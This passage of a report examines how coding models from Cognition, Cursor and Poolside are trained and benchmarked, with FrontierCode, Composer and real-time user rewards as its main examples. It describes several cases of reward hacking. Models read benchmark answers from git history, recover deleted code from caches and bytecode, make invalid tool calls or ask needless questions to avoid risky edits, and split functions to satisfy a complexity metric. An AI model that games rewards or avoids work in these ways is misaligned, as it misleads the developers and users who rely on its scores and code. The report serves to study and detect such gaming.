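Each task's author also plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then tries an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

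In one task that shows what the maintainers look for, a project needed a single new function, LOG_WARNING, to print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output was identical, so no test of the program's behavior could detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place.

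### What the FrontierCode scores show

In June, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks. Cognition has revised the benchmark twice since then. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks with 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. On 24 November, Cognition published scores of 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, 43.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 41.3% for its own SWE-2.1.

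The most useful way to see the effect of training is to compare Cognition's models with the open models they started from. The figures for SWE-1.7 come from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026).

| FrontierCode version | Starting model | After Cognition's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Kimi K2.7 Code, 30.1% | SWE-1.7, 42.3% |
| 1.1 | Kimi K3, 44.2% | SWE-2, 50.0% |
| 2.0 | Kimi K3, 17.7% | SWE-2, 23.9% |
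| 2.0 | Kimi K3, 17.7% | SWE-2.1, 41.3% |

What SWE-2 learned in training carried over to the new tasks. Its lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. SWE-2's score dropped by half on the new version, but Kimi K3's dropped by almost the same number of points, so the drop doesn't suggest that training had taught SWE-2 the quirks of the old version.

These gains don't show that quality graders work. A patch must be correct to score, so a model that fixes more bugs will score higher even if its style doesn't change. Cognition credits much of SWE-2.1's improvement to training for general intelligence and long tasks, but makes no similar claim about quality graders.

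FrontierCode is only partly independent of Cognition, which designed it, runs it and sells some of the models it ranks. Pan and colleagues say the company has been refining its principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and now in training, so the benchmark and the training graders may miss the same problems. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. Competitors' models rank above Cognition's own, which helps the company's credibility.

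Even so, FrontierCode measures something that ordinary tests don't. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% and SWE-1.7 scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which relies on tests. On FrontierCode, they scored 25.6% and 42.3%. Some of this wider gap may reflect harder tasks rather than worse code.

### Adding a reward for each new side effect

In its March 2026 account of Composer 2, Cursor is more open about what went wrong in training. Besides rewarding correct solutions, Cursor rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalized poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also used the length penalty described earlier.

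According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model sometimes started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed because it monitored training for unexpected behavior, and it occasionally added rewards in response.

The report doesn't explain either side effect. The length penalty could have contributed to the comments, because it weights thinking and the text of tool calls separately. If the penalty per token is higher for thinking, a policy can reduce its total penalty by moving its reasoning into the code it writes. The terminal can also read, search and edit files, so a policy could complete most tasks with it alone, and a reward for the finished code wouldn't discourage that. Users would still notice, because comments full of reasoning clutter their files.

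Like RIFL's two extra criteria, these rewards cover only problems that somebody has noticed, and each is another score the policy can learn to exploit. Cursor doesn't report whether its added rewards caused side effects.

Cursor also built an evaluation that uses rubrics to judge the quality of Composer 2's code and comments, but the main results in the report cover accuracy and cost. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers, accuracy rose from 36.0% for the starting model to 61.3% for Composer 2. This is strong evidence that the model became more capable, but it doesn't show whether the style rewards improved style.

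### Hidden answers and hints in Composer 2.5

For the next model, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In some of them, the policy has to reimplement a feature that an agent deleted from a working program. The program's existing tests check the result.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that as the model became more capable, it found workarounds for its coding tasks. It once found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents. Both workarounds took skill, and a human engineer might use them to recover lost code, but training rewarded the model for finding existing answers when the task was supposed to teach it to write the code itself.

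Poolside, which also trains coding models, had the same trouble. Its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend. Staff became suspicious because no other benchmark had moved. The model had been reading the solutions in the project's git history, the record of past changes to its code, and removing that history didn't end the problem.

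Access to answers can also inflate the benchmark scores of finished models. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access on SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 87.1% to 73.0%. Since version 1.1, FrontierCode has given a score of zero to runs it flags for unfair internet use.

For style and communication, Composer 2.5's training used a method that doesn't depend on the final reward. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one confusing explanation hardly changes the reward for the whole session. Cursor instead corrects the particular message:

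1. It picks a message where the model could have done better, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
2. It inserts a short hint before that message, in this case a reminder of which tools are available.
3. It computes the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token when it can see the hint.
4. It trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint, for that message only.

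Cursor's hint method may be harder to game than a style score, because the policy isn't rewarded for a judge's score but trained toward what it would have written with the hint. A person or model still has to choose the messages and write the hints, and the policy would learn any mistakes in either step. Cursor applied the method to behaviors from coding style to communication, but it published no comparison with a run without hints.

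### Training on what users do

Cursor also trains models on the behavior of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its usual evaluations and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

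Cursor ran an A/B test on changes to Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Most company reports don't include a controlled comparison like this.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stayed in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the first two are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check. The share of edits that stay can also rise if the model attempts only safe edits, and the published results don't include how often each version made edits.

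That concern is realistic, because Composer learned to avoid risky work in two ways. One way was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the behavior.

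The model also avoided penalties for bad code by asking the user to clarify requests, since part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is useful when a request is unclear, but on risky tasks it never scored worse than editing, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behavior.

The incentive is the same in both cases. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects, and 0 for avoiding the edit. A policy with a 20% chance of success would average −0.6 by trying, so it gets more reward by avoiding the edit, as it would at any chance below 50%. A penalty of 0.4 for asking a question instead of editing would lower that threshold to 30%. PurpCode's reward for refusing to write code created a similar incentive.

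Jackson and colleagues also mention that models can learn to split code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. Dividing a function with 12 branches into four functions with three branches each reduces the highest score from 12 to 3, but a reader has to follow the same logic across four functions. They give this as a general example of reward hacking and don't describe how anyone detected or fixed it.

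### What users notice, and when

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk with live users but harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to finish their work, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

The two hacks they describe give this argument only limited support. In both, the policy exploited the rules Cursor used to turn behavior into rewards, rather than fooling a user. One rule discarded failures, and the other did not account for work the model avoided. Cursor also discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring, not through user complaints.

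Users quickly notice problems that get in their way. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that staff noticed overthinking and excessive self-checking when they used the model. Users later complained about SWE-1.7's long exploration. A programmer can tell within minutes that an agent is slow, that it changed files nobody asked it to touch, or that the feature still doesn't work. Cursor receives feedback within an hour of most edits, so that feedback can reflect all of these problems.

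An hour is too short to reveal many of the qualities that maintainers care about. The programmer who asked for the 29 February fix tries the booking page, sees that it works and moves on. The copied module stays in the codebase and nobody sends a dissatisfied message, so the patch does well on both of Cursor's measures. The problem appears months later, when somebody changes the date rules in only one of the two modules. Users would also miss the mixed warnings in the LOG_WARNING task, and a database query without a safeguard against injection would go unnoticed until someone attacked it. Some users review code carefully and would catch these faults at once, but a reward based on typical behavior also reflects users who accept a patch because it runs.

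Waiting longer for feedback would conflict with the training method. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the current version of the model or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimizing. With a new version every five hours, feedback that took 90 days would apply to a model 432 versions behind the current one. They expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a complete result. Those judgments should reveal more functional faults, but they will still come long before the next programmer has to change the code.

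Graders for maintainability therefore have to predict later maintenance problems. FrontierCode's maintainers make these predictions from experience with their own projects, and its criteria could in principle serve as training rewards. The model's reward would then depend on how an LLM judge interprets those predictions. If the model learned to satisfy the judge without writing better code, Cursor's users would be slow to notice.
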